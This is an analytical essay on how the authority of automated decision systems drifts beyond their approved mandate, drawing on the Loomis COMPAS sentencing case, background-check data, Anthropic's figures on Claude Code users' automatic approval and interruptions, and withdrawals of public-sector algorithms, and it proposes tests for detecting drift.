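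The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check how COMPAS had calculated his scores, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores came from data about groups and took gender into account. In July 2016 the court ruled against him. According to *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, a Wisconsin public defenders' note on the case, the decision was unanimous, even though the developer of COMPAS says he did not design it for sentencing.

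The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that appeared in the report, and could argue that the scores were wrong. They also reasoned that a judge who weighed the scores with other factors was still sentencing him as an individual. A tool that ignored gender, in their view, would give inaccurate scores for both men and women, because men reoffend more often on average.

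The court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor on supervision. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Reports with a score must carry written warnings, including that nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population.

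These limits are hard to apply. Judges may use COMPAS to help decide whether an offender can safely live in the community, but not whether to send the offender to prison. These are nearly the same question, because prison is the usual alternative. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. But a judge who lists other reasons may still have given the score a lot of weight, perhaps without realizing it.

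The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but said so only after Loomis had challenged it. A researcher could measure how much effective authority the software has by comparing the sentences of similar offenders with and without a score in their reports.

#### What the justices knew about COMPAS

In New York's study, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.71, so it would rank a probationer who was later rearrested above one who was not about 71% of the time. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, described the result as "71% accuracy", which would normally mean that 71% of predictions were correct. Her mistake supports her argument that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions about it, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

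The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also cited ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) and its companion analysis. ProPublica found that in one Florida county COMPAS was far more likely to overestimate the risk of reoffending for black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe disputes the analysis. The court required a warning about the issue without trying to settle it.

The court decided that the constitution permits judges to consider COMPAS, a lower standard than showing that the tool improves sentencing. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from equivant, which now sells the software, announced that Wisconsin "can continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing decisions". That is accurate, but a corrections department could easily mistake it for evidence that the tool works.

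### When only the data moves

Data can also take on a new purpose, as the COMPAS tool did, while the system that produced it stays the same. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) examines criminal background checks through in-depth interviews and an analysis of 104 New Jersey residents' records from public and private sources. Courts and other agencies created the data to process criminal cases, but companies now sell it in background reports and predictive risk scores, which can affect whether a person gets a job or an apartment.

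Lageson found data that was incorrect, misleading or impossible for the people it described to find out about. Even a correct record can mislead. A court needs to note that prosecutors charged someone, even if they later dropped the case, but an employer who sees only the charge may assume the person was guilty. Many people in the study gave up trying to correct their records.

Lageson calls this function creep, but it can happen without any change in a decision system. The court's database may still do exactly what the court approved, and the employer may have properly approved its own screening software, but neither has to consider the whole route the data takes between them. A study of 104 people in one state cannot show how common the errors are nationally, but it gives an employer good reason to ask who first collected the data and why.

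### Less review, or a different kind

Manuals can show that a tool has a new purpose, but they seldom show whether people still check its work. Usage logs are better evidence of that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without asking and can interrupt it while it works.

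| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Automatic approval may have increased because people check the agent less as they grow used to it. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users have switched to a different kind of oversight. Users have little need to interrupt the agent when they approve every action, but once they let it run, they have to watch for trouble and step in.

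The reasons for the interruptions give this explanation only moderate support. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user already had enough help. If these shares apply to users at every level of experience, experienced users correct or inform the agent in about 2.9% of turns, compared with 1.6% for new users. Nobody knows how many mistakes they miss. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical than Anthropic and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

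The default setting may explain part of the change. New users start with manual approval, and some who wanted automatic approval from the start may have taken a while to turn it on. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting.

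Researchers could rule this out by following the same people from their first session to their 750th. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person, so it is poorly suited to showing how individuals change.

An individual's settings also show little about what an organization has approved. If a programmer turns on automatic approval after a year, Anthropic's figures would look the same whether the employer had always allowed this or had forbidden it, and only the second case is drift. The figures also leave out later checks, such as a colleague's review of the code before release. But they record what people did, so they usefully supplement surveys in which firms reported moving away from unreviewed changes.

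Anthropic acknowledges that the results may not apply to other work. A programmer can often check code by running it, but a nurse has no such test for a denial of care. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the denials that Cigna's doctors signed at 1.2 seconds each also suggest that compulsory approval can add very little protection.

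### Systems that public bodies gave up

Delegation can also shrink. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020.

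Eighteen of the 61 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The other 43 were actual withdrawals, three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after the system had gone into use. The table covers all 61 because Redden and colleagues did not separate the reasons for bans from the reasons for withdrawals.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
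| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The factors add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, so a cancellation usually had more than one cause. Pressure from outside the department was common once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that had reached that stage, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 cancellations involved investigative or critical media coverage. "Legal action" includes nine cases in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing.

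Sometimes a regulator's investigation was enough to get a system withdrawn. Clearview AI stopped offering its facial recognition service in Canada in response to an investigation by privacy commissioners. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of a predictive policing system during its trial, and the review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system.

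The search method probably makes public pressure look more important than it is. Researchers can easily find systems that newspapers have criticized, but a department has little reason to announce that it let a contract expire. Redden and colleagues also had no complete list of systems in use, so they could not say what share public bodies withdraw.

Use can also decline without a formal cancellation. The Dutch intelligence officers stopped using their algorithm's predictions while it was still officially in service, so a search for cancelled systems would have missed this case. The software did less than its mandate allowed while people believed it was still in use, whereas approvers usually worry about software doing more than its mandate allows.

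### A test for drift

One test for drift is whether someone with authority made a new decision based on evidence about the new use. If nobody with authority decided, the system has drifted. If someone did but had evidence only about the old use, the change has formal approval, but nobody knows whether the system is good enough for its new role. COMPAS in Wisconsin was close to the second case. The court had the authority to permit its use in sentencing, but there was no validation study from the state and little evidence that the scores improved sentences.

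#### A vendor's silent update

Suppose the vendor of the claims office's software changes its model without telling anyone. The office still uses the software for the same patients, and nurses still read every file, but the average predicted stay falls from 17 days to 16. If the nurses accept the predictions, an office with 2,000 patients a year will pay for 2,000 fewer days of care each year. The vendor's engineers will have caused that reduction, though they have no authority to decide when the office stops paying.

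A product update counts as drift if the committee approved only a particular version, because the update then goes beyond the mandate. If the committee approved the product together with any future updates, the update is within the mandate, but the committee has agreed to something it could not have tested.

Under strict re-approval rules, every material update would go back to the committee, which is impractical for software that changes constantly. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as improving daily. The committee could instead set limits in advance. The office would keep 500 old cases, run them through each new version before using it, and hold back any update that changed more than ten predictions by over a day. An update within those limits would not count as drift, because the committee would already have approved the limits and the test.

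The office should compare the predictions case by case. If an update shortens 100 predicted stays by three days and lengthens another 100 by three days, the average does not change, but 200 patients get different predictions. The arrangement also depends on a contract that lets the office delay updates.

#### A reviewer who stops disagreeing

Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with assessments such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the software does not take into account. Suppose a reviewer who used to disagree that often has accepted the last 50 assessments in a row. If she still had a 10% chance of disagreeing with each one, independently of the others, the chance of such a run would be only about one in 200, so something has probably changed.

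A reviewer's record of overrides doesn't show why she has started overriding the software less often. The reason may be harmless: the software might have improved, the recent cases might have been simpler, or she might have learned that her earlier overrides were usually mistaken. But she might also have stopped reading the files.

A supervisor could test whether a reviewer is still checking the software's output by adding 20 cases with deliberate errors, while making sure that no decision in those cases takes effect. If she catches 18, she is still reviewing, and her agreement with the software doesn't indicate drift. If she catches only two, the software is effectively making decisions that the mandate gave to her. Its autonomy has drifted, although nobody chose this or could say when it began.

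A supervisor who sees the result and does nothing has not made a fresh decision. Requiring her to override one case in ten would not fix this, because she could pick the cases at random. If the tests show that her review rarely improves decisions in some kinds of case, she could show the approver that evidence and ask to let the software decide those cases alone.
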